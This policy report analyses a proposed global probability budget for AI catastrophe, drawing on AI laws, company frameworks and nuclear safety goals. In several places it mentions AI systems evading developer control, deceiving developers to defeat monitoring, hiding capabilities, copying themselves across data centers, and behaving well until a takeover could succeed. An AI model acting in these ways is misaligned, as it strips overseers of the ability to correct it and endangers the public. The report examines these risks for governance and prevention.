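# Limiting the probability of AI catastrophe by a shared global budget

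## What a probability budget for AI catastrophe would be

A probability budget for AI catastrophe is an agreed limit on the total probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a defined catastrophe, such as the death of most of humanity. The states, companies and projects that create the risk would divide the total among themselves, and each would stay within its share. No treaty contains such a limit. The most similar idea in public policy is the remaining carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) the world can still emit and keep warming below a stated level with a stated probability.

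A working budget would have five parts. The parties must define the event, since a ceiling on "catastrophe" binds nobody until they agree whether a million deaths would count or only extinction. They must set a numerical limit and the period it covers. Somebody must estimate the actual probability of catastrophe from AI development, so that it can be compared with the limit. Each state, developer or project then receives a suballocation, which is its share of the total. Finally, the parties need a review at which they can change the estimate, the shares or the limit in response to new evidence. A weakness in one part undermines the others. For example, a limit of one in a million has little effect if competent estimators cannot agree whether the present risk is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

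### One system and the whole world

Safety engineers use "risk" to mean the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) apply this definition to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated risk that a company or regulator will accept. A capability threshold, by contrast, is a level of AI ability that triggers safeguards and serves as a proxy for risk. They argue that risk thresholds are more principled but that risk estimates are "still highly unreliable", so they advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

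Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity. By that measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths equals the certain loss of a thousand people. A probability budget treats likelihood and severity separately by fixing the severity in the definition of the event and limiting the likelihood.

A risk threshold usually applies to one system or one unit of activity. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The rule doesn't limit the number of hours flown, so if airlines fly ten times as much, they can have ten times as many crashes and still comply. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a treaty with the same gap. A laboratory could build a general AI system if it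 showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of it was below, for example, 0.002% a year. Fifty models at that level could together carry a risk of about 0.1% a year, and the treaty would still allow a fifty-first. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, warns of the same pattern in ethics, where theories that give some moral reasons absolute priority can, once risk is involved, permit each of two actions but forbid doing both.

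Some work on AI risk already uses the word "budget", but for the risk allowed to a single developer or AI system. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems, preferably stated per unit of time. It then treats this tolerance as a budget that a single developer may "spend", with a larger portion going, for instance, to coding ability and the cyberattacks it might enable. If ten developers each treated the whole tolerance as their own, society could end up with ten times the risk it had accepted. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for monitoring AI risk continuously, defines the budget for a single AI system as the sum of the maximum risks allowed to its datasets, hardware and models.

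Common standards would narrow the gap but not close it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has acknowledged that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers, not just one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes this statement in support of a shared minimum standard for all companies. But a minimum standard would still apply to each company separately, and the paper finds no existing instrument that could enforce even that. California's AI safety law, SB-53, penalises developers only for departing from their own frameworks.

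Many developers measure marginal risk, the difference a new model makes relative to some baseline, which may be a competitor's latest model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that when baselines shift, absolute risk can rise undetected across the whole field, and they list measuring this accumulation as an open problem. If each release adds 10% to the risk of the one before, an increase that may look tolerable, the risk after 24 releases is almost ten times what it was. The main attraction of a global budget over thresholds for single systems is that it would count the total risk.

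### Annual and cumulative limits

The parties could state the limit in two ways. An annual limit caps the probability that the catastrophe happens in any one year, given that it has not happened before. A cumulative limit caps the probability that it happens at any time within a stated period. If the annual probability *p* stays constant, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − *p*, the chance of getting through *n* years is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, and the cumulative probability is what is left over:

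P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A small yearly risk adds up over time. If the fifty models above have a combined risk of 0.1% a year, the probability of a catastrophe over 75 years, roughly a human lifetime, is 1 − 0.999^75, or about 7.2% (one in fourteen).

If the parties want no more than a 1% chance of catastrophe over the same 75 years, they can allow a constant annual probability of at most 1 − 0.99^(1/75), or about 0.013%. This limit is between seven and eight times stricter than 0.1%.

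The two kinds of limit also permit different behavior. Under the cumulative limit of 1%, the world could run a 0.5% risk in one year if it then held the remaining 74 years to about 0.007% each. An annual limit of 0.013% would forbid this. But an annual limit alone does not cap the total risk over the long run. At 0.1% a year, the cumulative probability passes 63% after a thousand years and keeps rising toward certainty.

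### The risk contracts proposal

The earliest direct proposal for a budget of this kind appears to be *Risk Contracts*, a 2016 post on LessWrong, an internet forum that has long discussed AI risk. Its author called it a "crackpot idea" in the title and, according to its time stamps, wrote it in 35 minutes, but it is more specific than much that came later. People would trade rights to endanger the world as firms trade permits to emit CO2, and anyone could run a dangerous experiment after buying enough of the budget.

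Under the example rules, an agent begins with a budget, say a 5 × 10⁻¹² chance of destroying the world, and for each action subtracts the probability that the action destroys it. Before passing part of its budget to someone else, an agent must also subtract the probability that the recipient will break the terms, and it must refuse the deal if its own share is too small to cover this. Whoever creates a new intelligent agent must give it a budget on the same conditions. In the comments, the author suggested starting shares of 10⁻¹⁵ for every person alive in 2016. With about 7.4 billion people, the world total would be roughly seven in a million, for all time.

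The author had self-improving AI in mind and estimated roughly how much safety work the rules would require. If each AI builds a successor and the chain has no planned end, a finite budget has to cover an endless series, so each AI can leave its successor only a fixed fraction of its own budget, for example half. If one extra unit of safety work halves the risk, the first generation needs one unit, the second two, the third three, and the total grows with the square of the number of generations. This model is severely simplified, but the result carries over to any cumulative limit without an end date, because the permitted risk per step has to shrink toward zero.

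One commenter argued that budgets are the wrong tool because nobody can measure a chance of destroying the world to twelve decimal places, whereas CO2 is easy to measure. The commenter thought an agent would do better to weigh harms against benefits each time. The author replied that this fails when many agents cannot easily coordinate, since each might accept a one-in-a-thousand risk to the world for a huge private gain. This is a good reply, because if a thousand people each took that risk, the world would face a 63% chance of destruction.

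The commenter's other two objections were about the arithmetic. The first was that "the budget replenishes". On Thursday, a drive to the cinema looks like a small chance of death. By Saturday, the driver is safely home, has lost nothing, and has a whole future to risk again. The second was that the scheme subtracts probabilities where it should multiply them. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette seven times with a six-chambered revolver, spinning the cylinder before each pull. Adding the probabilities uses up 7/6 of a budget, which is more than certainty, but the real chance of death is 1 − (5/6)^7, about 72%. The player could also reduce the amount deducted from 7/6 to 0.72 by declaring the seven pulls a single event.

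The author replied to the point about multiplication that the error is negligible for small probabilities. This is true only if the total is small as well as each part, a condition the author left out. If a million acts each carry a one-in-a-million risk, the risks add up to 100%, but the true probability of at least one catastrophe is 63% if the acts are independent. For a total of 1%, the discrepancy is at most about 0.005 percentage points, too little for anyone to gain by relabelling events. Adding also errs on the safe side, because by Boole's inequality the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate probabilities, even when the events are not independent. Covering dependent events matters for AI because one flaw in a common training method could affect many models at once. Engineers use the inequality for the same purpose. *Probabilistic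 Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) uses it to split one overall limit on failure into individual bounds, and compares this to allocating a scarce resource.

The author's reply on measurement, that upper bounds are enough, is logically sound but weak in practice. If every party's bound is valid and the bounds sum to less than the limit, the true total is also below the limit. But someone has to establish the bounds. Another commenter pointed to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that failed in 1998 although its models, built on prize-winning economics, had shown little risk. The author's example was rocket design, where engineers calculate failure rates for components and duplicate the critical ones. Tests can support a bound there, but a bound for a new kind of AI rests on an argument that may be wrong. If a mistaken safety argument would leave a 1%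 chance of catastrophe, certifying a risk of 5 × 10⁻¹² would require the chance of a mistake to be no more than one in two billion. Honestly estimated upper bounds for AI will therefore be loose and will exhaust a small budget at once. If the lowest figure that reviewers could defend for a project were 2%, the project could not be allowed under a world budget of 1%, whatever its real risk. In effect, the budget would put the burden of proof on the developer, which some supporters might welcome, rather than create a market in measured risk.

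### What can remain of a budget

The replenishment objection is harder to answer because it is correct about probability. The chance of a catastrophe next year does not include the risk that the world ran last year and survived. The author denied this, replying that the fraction of possible futures an agent had spoiled should count against that agent, whichever future it then found itself in.

Whether the *limit* should start afresh is a separate question, which engineers who plan routes for driverless trucks have faced in practice. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) studied planners that look *N* steps ahead, take one step, and then plan again with the same allowance. In the worst case, such a planner uses the whole allowance on the first step every time, and the total risk can reach *N* times the intended limit. If governments set a limit of 1% over 75 years,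 but used all of it in the first year and renewed it in full each January, the cumulative probability of catastrophe would reach 53% after 75 years.

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose a running risk budget. It starts at a fixed amount, grows by a small allowance at each step, and shrinks by the risk of each action taken, whether or not harm results. They prove that the total risk then stays within the starting amount plus the allowances, which amounts to combining a cumulative limit with an annual one. However, the proof also requires that the truck can always make an emergency stop within the remaining budget, and it counts a stationary truck as safe. AI development has no stop known to be safe in this way, since halting new training leaves existing systems in use.

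Decision theorists have argued over the same point. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) quotes the economist Mark Machina, who held that risk a person has borne without harm is gone "in the sense of having been consumed", not because it was irrelevant. The economist Peter Hammond defended the opposing principle, a narrow form of consequentialism in which a choice should depend only on the options still open and never on past dangers. The commenter on LessWrong reasoned as Hammond would. A government that accepts Hammond's principle will want to reopen a cumulative limit after every year it survives, and only a commitment made in advance gives it a reason not to. The dispute doesn't affect how a budget is divided among parties, because the risks that several developers run in the same year add up and none of them is in the past yet.

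Past emissions count against a carbon budget because CO2 emitted decades ago is still warming the planet, but past catastrophe risk counts against an AI budget only because the parties promised to limit the total. The parties therefore have to choose what "remaining budget" means for AI. Under an annual limit, it is the part of this year's allowance that no one has yet taken up, and it is meant to renew each January. Under a cumulative limit, it is the risk still permitted for the rest of the period. If the limit is L and the world has already run a cumulative risk S, the remaining budget is (L − S)/(1 − S). With a limit of 1% and 0.4% already run, about 0.6% remains, whereas a government that let the budget replenish would claim the full 1%.

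One part of AI risk does accumulate like a stock. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Any danger the model poses continues until defences improve. Ten such models, each with a 0.002% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, could together pose a risk of as much as 0.02% a year. That would exceed the 0.013% a year that a 1% limit over 75 years allows, even if nobody trained another system.

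## What laws and company policies count as an AI catastrophe

The parties to a budget could start from existing definitions of AI catastrophe. Legislators and AI companies have written some, mostly to settle what developers must assess and report, and researchers have written others for surveys and forecasting tournaments. The main American legal definition starts at just over 50 casualties, while some research definitions start at the death of a tenth of humanity.

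### Legal definitions

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls it the first American law on frontier AI safety. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

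- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a human did it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The figure of 50 seems to have come more from bargaining than from analysis. An earlier draft, reviewed by a California Assembly committee, set the cut-off at more than 100 people. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) describes such thresholds as a compromise between people worried about AI, who want them lower, and industry, which wants them higher. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review what counts as a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, but the act does not require it to review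 what counts as catastrophic.

New York copied California's definition almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act. The governor signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

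Anthropic has tried to get the same thresholds into federal law. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of proposals for governments published in June 2026, recommended a definition in line with SB 53. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft keeps the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion but makes them a condition for blocking a model, whereas California uses them to determine what a developer must assess and disclose. To block a model under the draft, the government would also have to convince a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

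The draft is not law, and Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state legislation. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that the threshold came directly from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate it. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, has been before Congress since July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Either bill would override both SB 53 and RAISE, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), so the state definitions may not last.

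The European Union's AI Act defines its most serious category, "systemic risk", without a casualty figure. A systemic risk is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a way to show that it complies with the act. Each company that signs sets its own acceptable level of risk.

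None of these texts contains a probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance and a one-in-ten-thousand chance could both be "foreseeable and material", so the parties to a budget could use these laws to define how severe a catastrophe must be, but they would have to set the acceptable probability themselves.

### Company and research definitions

OpenAI sets a much higher threshold than California does. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, a harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Most companies are less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve companies' policies and found that their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no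 measurable condition attached.

Researchers usually mean something even larger by "catastrophe". MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm for each of 24 AI risks from 2025 to 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", means more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. For a tournament it ran in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in world population below 5,000. AI Impacts, another research group, has asked AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humans, so its question also covers a permanent loss of human control. Answers to such surveys depend heavily on which of these events respondents have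 in mind.

| Definition | Deaths or injuries | Money | Time window | Causal link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | Single incident | Model "materially contributes" through listed conduct |
| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Risk must be imminent | Bioweapon, cyberattack or escape from control |
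| EU AI Act and code | No number | No number | None | Risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None | Harm not possible without frontier AI |
| MIT FutureTech | More than 1 million dead, or an existential threat | $100 billion or more | 2025–2030 | Harm from one of 24 AI risks |
| Forecasting tournament, catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity | None | Any five years | AI as the cause |
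| Forecasting tournament, extinction | Fewer than 5,000 survivors | None | By a stated year | AI as the cause |
| AI Impacts survey | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | None in the main question | Future AI advances as the cause |

The money column can mislead anyone drafting a treaty. Dividing each monetary cut-off by the matching number of people gives an implied exchange rate: $20 million per casualty in California, something like $100 million at OpenAI, and $100,000 per death on the MIT scale. On the MIT scale, a financial crash that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would rank with a million deaths. The scale also has no category for losses between $10 billion, where "severe" ends, and $100 billion, where "catastrophic" begins. California's monetary cut-off is low enough that cybercrime has exceeded it without a frontier model. A White House assessment put the damage from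 NotPetya, a cyberattack in 2017, at about $10 billion. A budget meant to protect lives should probably leave money out or limit monetary losses separately.

### How the severity cut-off drives the number

Small disasters are more common than large ones, so the probability of an AI catastrophe falls as the cut-off for counting one rises. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that the chance of an AI event with more than *x* deaths falls in proportion to *x*^−0.5. Raising the cut-off from 50 deaths to 800 million, roughly a tenth of humanity, would multiply *x* by 16 million and divide the probability by the square root of that, 4,000.

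If the chance of an event with more than 50 deaths were 10% a year, the other cut-offs would give these figures:

| Cut-off (deaths) | Annual probability of a larger event |
|---|---|
| 50 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% |
| 1 million | 0.07% |
| 800 million | 0.0025% |

In this imaginary world, the limit is 0.013% a year (1% over 75 years). If "catastrophe" means at least 800 million deaths, the risk from AI is a fifth of the limit, so development is permitted. If it means at least a million deaths, the risk is five times the limit, and with a cut-off of 50 deaths it is about 750 times the limit. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about AI and adopt the same limit, but disagree about whether anyone may train another model because they define "catastrophe" differently.

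The ratio is very sensitive to the exponent. With an exponent of 0.25, an event above 50 deaths is only 63 times as likely as one above 800 million, but with an exponent of 1 it is 16 million times as likely. A smooth curve may also be the wrong shape for AI. Many people who worry about extinction expect it to come from an AI system that takes control of the world, and such a system would kill more than a thousand people. If a takeover that killed everyone had a probability of 0.1% a year, the chance of exceeding any cut-off would be at least 0.1%. The 10% probability of an event above 50 deaths would then be at most 100 times the probability of one above 800 million.

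A strong argument for a high cut-off is that the largest events account for most of the expected deaths. If world population caps the toll at 8 billion, the curve in the example implies about 126,000 expected deaths a year. Events that kill more than 800 million people account for about 84% of those deaths, although only one event in 4,000 is that large. A budget that aims to reduce expected deaths should therefore concentrate on the largest events, but nobody can observe how often they happen.

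### Loss of control without deaths

SB 53 lists a model's evasion of control among the causes of catastrophe, but only if it could lead to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An AI system that escaped and copied itself across the world's data centers without doing measurable harm would not meet the definition unless someone could show a material risk that it would do such harm later. The European code treats loss of control as a systemic risk in its own right and describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The MIT FutureTech scale classifies a permanent authoritarian regime or a total surveillance state as catastrophic even if nobody dies.

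The case for counting such events is that they may be irreversible. Mowshowitz objects to comparing frontier AI with workplace or chemical hazards because AI mistakes could include permanent loss of control over the future. Under a budget that counted only deaths, permanent AI rule would count as a success as long as the population stayed alive. Any deaths that did occur might also be counted too late, decades after people could last have prevented them.

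A clause covering permanent loss of control to AI is hard to draft. Control can be lost gradually over years as companies and governments hand decisions to AI systems, so unlike a death, the loss may have no clear date, and people living through it could reasonably disagree about whether it had happened. Inspectors also can't confirm that a loss is permanent, because that depends on the future. A workable clause would have to use an observable stand-in, such as an AI system that its developer and the relevant governments have tried and failed to shut down for 30 days. This would count some escapes that people later reversed, but that seems better than leaving out the outcome that many supporters of a budget most want to prevent.

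### How much AI must contribute

Catastrophes rarely have one cause. If terrorists release an engineered virus after asking an AI model for help with laboratory problems, the model, the terrorists, the DNA supplier and the failure of public health agencies all contribute. SB 53 requires the model to "materially contribute" to the harm, and it excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. New York's original bill was narrower. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. OpenAI's framework covers only harms that people could not have caused, at that scale or cost, with existing tools and without frontier AI.

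Suppose that the chance of an engineered pandemic with more than a million deaths is 0.2% a year without AI and 0.5% with it, and that every attacker would use an AI model if one were available. If AI only has to make a material contribution, the whole 0.5% counts toward the budget, whereas under a counterfactual test only the increase of 0.3 percentage points does. If the pandemic happens, the probability that AI made the difference is 0.3/0.5, or 60%, but no investigation could establish whether these attackers would have succeeded without it. There might be little evidence even of whether they used a model, because a copy running on their own computers leaves no record with the developer.

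The counterfactual test measures the danger that AI adds, which is what a budget is supposed to limit. But it needs an estimate of a world without AI, and that estimate gets harder to make every year. Material contribution is easier to establish after the event. It overstates the risk, which is safer than understating it. Its main drawback is that parties would use up part of their budget on dangers that existed before AI. Two developers' models could also both materially contribute to the same attack, so parties would have to count a shared event only once in the world total.

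The parties would also need a rule on offsets. If AI-designed vaccines cut the risk of natural pandemics by 0.3% a year, a developer whose model added the same amount of risk could argue that its net contribution to pandemic risk was zero. The vaccines may be a good reason to build the model, but a ceiling that allows offsets no longer limits the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anthropic proposes a threshold of 10^25, but only for companies above a certain revenue or research budget. A smaller or more efficient model could cause as many deaths without meeting either definition, so a global ceiling should not depend on the size of the model or its maker.

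### Misuse, accident and war

SB 53's list of conduct covers deliberate misuse and some kinds of uncontrolled behavior but leaves out many ordinary accidents. If a model helped run a power grid under human supervision, and its error caused a blackout that killed 500 people in a heatwave, the event would appear to fall outside all three categories. The model would not have built a weapon, evaded anyone's control or acted without oversight. The single-incident requirement also excludes slower harms, such as a series of cyberattacks that each cost $200 million.

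These definitions mostly leave out war. SB 53 and RAISE both exclude "lawful activity of the federal government", and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an AI early-warning system mistook a satellite launch for an attack and a president lawfully ordered a nuclear strike in response, hundreds of millions of people could die, and SB 53 would not count it as a catastrophe. State legislators may have little choice about this exemption because they do not control the armed forces, but it would be strange for a treaty among governments to leave out war.

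A single ceiling for all causes prevents parties from escaping the limit by relabelling a risk. Separate ceilings of 1% each for misuse, accident and war would allow a total of nearly 3%. A single ceiling also covers causes that nobody has listed. This matters because Stelling and colleagues found that most companies commit to almost nothing on identifying previously unknown risks and concentrate on fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks.

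The objection to pooling is that different people control the different risks. A developer that can make a model refuse to help with a virus has no way to make two nuclear powers trust each other. If AI in military systems added a 0.02% annual chance of nuclear war, that alone would exceed a pooled limit of 0.013%, and decisions made in defence ministries would leave civilian developers with no allowance. Governments would also have to reveal, or at least estimate, the risks of systems they keep secret. The parties could keep a single limit, defined by outcome, and divide it by cause, so that a military overrun reduced the military share first. If governments refused to include war at all, they would need to call the limit one on civilian AI risk and set it lower to leave room for the risk of war.

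### Events that nobody could audit

If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to record that the limit had failed. An audit of an extinction budget could therefore show only that extinction has not happened yet, whether the annual risk was one in a million or one in ten. Stelling and colleagues argue more generally that older industries such as aviation became safer by learning from accidents, and that irreversible or global harms remove that feedback.

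Even when an event would leave survivors, it may be too rare for inspectors to judge compliance by whether it has happened. Suppose the limit on an event with 800 million deaths is 0.013% a year and the true risk is 1% a year, about 75 times the limit. The world would still have a 90% chance of getting through ten years without the event, compared with 99.9% if everyone had complied, so an inspector could learn almost nothing from its absence over that period.

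The parties can count smaller events. They could also cap the probability of an AI event with more than 50 deaths at 1% a year. If the true probability was 10%, they would have a 65% chance of seeing at least one such event within ten years. If it was 1%, the chance would be just under 10%. Seeing at least one in that time would therefore raise the odds that the true probability was 10% rather than 1% almost sevenfold.

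Reporting rules already cover events smaller than a catastrophe. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control that injures one person, and a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. New York will allow 72 hours. The EU's AI Act counts a single death as a "serious incident". However, the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that legislators wrote that definition for finished AI systems and never adapted it to the underlying models.

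A limit on small events cannot replace the limit on large ones, because estimating the risk of large events from the rate of small ones depends on the shape of the curve. Good safeguards against misuse might prevent nearly all attacks with 50 deaths and do nothing to prevent a takeover. An AI system capable of a takeover might also behave well until it had a good chance of success. A clean record would then be weak evidence of safety, though a bad record would still be strong evidence of danger. Stelling and colleagues include hidden capabilities and evasion of restrictions among the ways advanced AI could defeat risk management.

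Parties would also have a reason to hide small events if each one reduced their share of the budget. California will publish its incident reports only once a year, in anonymized and aggregated form, and will withhold anything that would compromise trade secrets or national security. Other governments could not use these reports to check whether American developers had stayed within their limit.

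## Nuclear safety goals and what they limit

Nuclear regulators have set numerical targets for rare disasters since the 1980s. The best-known American target is that a reactor should have severe fuel damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed this figure in 1982 and has used versions of it since. The target applies to each reactor separately, so it does not limit the total risk for a country or the world.

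### How engineers estimate the risk

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to measure their frequency directly. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates, which they use to calculate how often such failures would combine to cause an accident. They call this method probabilistic risk assessment.

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then regulated British reactors, gave a simple example in the 1992 revision of *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). Suppose the main pumps that feed water to the boilers fail once in 100 years. The reactor should then shut down automatically, but the shutdown system fails once in 100,000 attempts. Multiplying the two gives a 1-in-10-million chance each year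 that the pumps fail and the reactor keeps running.

After a reactor shuts down, its fuel still gives off heat that emergency pumps must remove. To estimate how often those pumps fail, engineers draw a fault tree, which works backward from a failure to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Suppose a plant has two electric emergency pumps, each of which fails once in 100 attempts, and a shared power supply that fails once in 1,000. The pumps will both fail independently once in 10,000 attempts, but the power supply will disable them ten times as often. If the plant needs the pumps once in 100 years, it will lose all emergency cooling about once in 90,000 years. Replacing one electric pump with a steam-driven one makes that loss ten times rarer, because a power failure then disables only one pump. HSE describes inspectors demanding this kind of change.

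A full assessment covers thousands of sequences. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all sequences that end in severe fuel damage. In later stages, analysts estimate how much radioactive material would escape and how many people it would harm.

The total leaves out any accident sequence that nobody thought of. HSE warned readers not to take a result such as 1 in a million literally. In 1988 it estimated the chance of an uncontrolled release from a modern plant at about 1 in a million a year, but said the true figure could be as high as 1 in 100,000, to allow for human error and other things it could not calculate.

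### The dispute over the first estimate

The Reactor Safety Study, which the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen directed and the NRC published in 1975, was the first full assessment of this kind for American commercial reactors. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Three years later, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

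Failures with a shared cause were particularly hard to estimate. When the study's analysts did not know whether two systems would fail independently, they sometimes took the geometric mean of the probabilities for two extreme cases, one in which the failures were independent and one in which they always happened together. If each system fails once in 100 attempts, those probabilities are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and their geometric mean is 1 in 1,000. No measurement supports this midpoint, and the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

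Understating uncertainty can make a plant appear to meet a target that it misses, because the NRC compares its targets with the mean of the estimated range. Suppose the median estimate of core damage is 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and the uncertainty is lognormal, as nuclear analysts commonly assume. If there is a 5% chance that the true rate is more than three times the median, the mean is about 1 in 16,000, which meets the target of 1 in 10,000. If there is a 5% chance that the true rate is more than ten times the median, the mean is about 1 in 7,500, which misses the target even though the median is the same.

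### The American goals

After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain more clearly how safe a reactor should be. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an official NRC history from August 2025, describes what followed. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, drafted trial goals in 1980. The NRC held public workshops, tested a version of the goals for two years and adopted a final policy statement in 1986.

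The statement sets two qualitative goals. The first is that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health. The second is that their risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other viable ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

Two numerical objectives support these goals. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 translates these into annual risks of 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer.

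For routine work, the NRC relies on simpler targets for the reactor itself. It included the core damage limit of 1 in 10,000 in the trial version, left it out of the 1986 statement, and brought it back in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". The 1986 statement proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define the term. NRC staff worked on a definition for years. They gave up in 1993 because they found that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. The NRC later adopted a guideline of 1 in 100,000 for a "large early release", which means a major escape before people nearby can evacuate.

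The commissioners decided in 1990 that the calculations were too uncertain for the numerical objectives to serve as licensing requirements. The NRC mainly uses the goals to judge whether its regulations are adequate, and also to help decide when to demand upgrades at existing plants. If a plant already has adequate protection, the NRC must show that an upgrade would bring a substantial safety gain that justifies the cost. A cut in core damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 clearly counts as substantial. The goals therefore also protect operators from some demands for upgrades.

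The goals leave out some risks. The trial version excluded sabotage because the NRC had no basis for measuring it. No goal covers land contamination, although NRC staff later cited Chernobyl as evidence of how much it can matter. A budget for AI could not leave out deliberate attacks, because misuse is a large part of the risk.

### The British bands

Britain's limits grew out of a public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor. Its chairman, Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable so that Parliament and the public could debate them. HSE divided the annual risk of death to a member of the public into three bands:

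- above 1 in 10,000, roughly the risk of dying in a traffic accident, the risk is intolerable;
- below 1 in a million, roughly the risk of electrocution at home, it is broadly acceptable;
- between the two, it is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable, taking cost into account.

HSE set the ceiling for workers at 1 in 1,000 and adopted a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for the public near new nuclear stations. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates British reactors, still treats tolerability as central to its framework.

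The duty to keep reducing risk in the middle band matters as much as the numerical limits, because it stops operators from treating the ceiling as an allowance to use up. Under a probability budget, a developer would have a strong incentive to use its whole share, especially if it could sell whatever it didn't need. The parties might therefore need a similar duty.

### American changes in 2025 and 2026

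In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its rules by November 23, 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). As of August 2025, the NRC had never amended the 1986 policy statement, and its main changes since then concern how it licenses plants.

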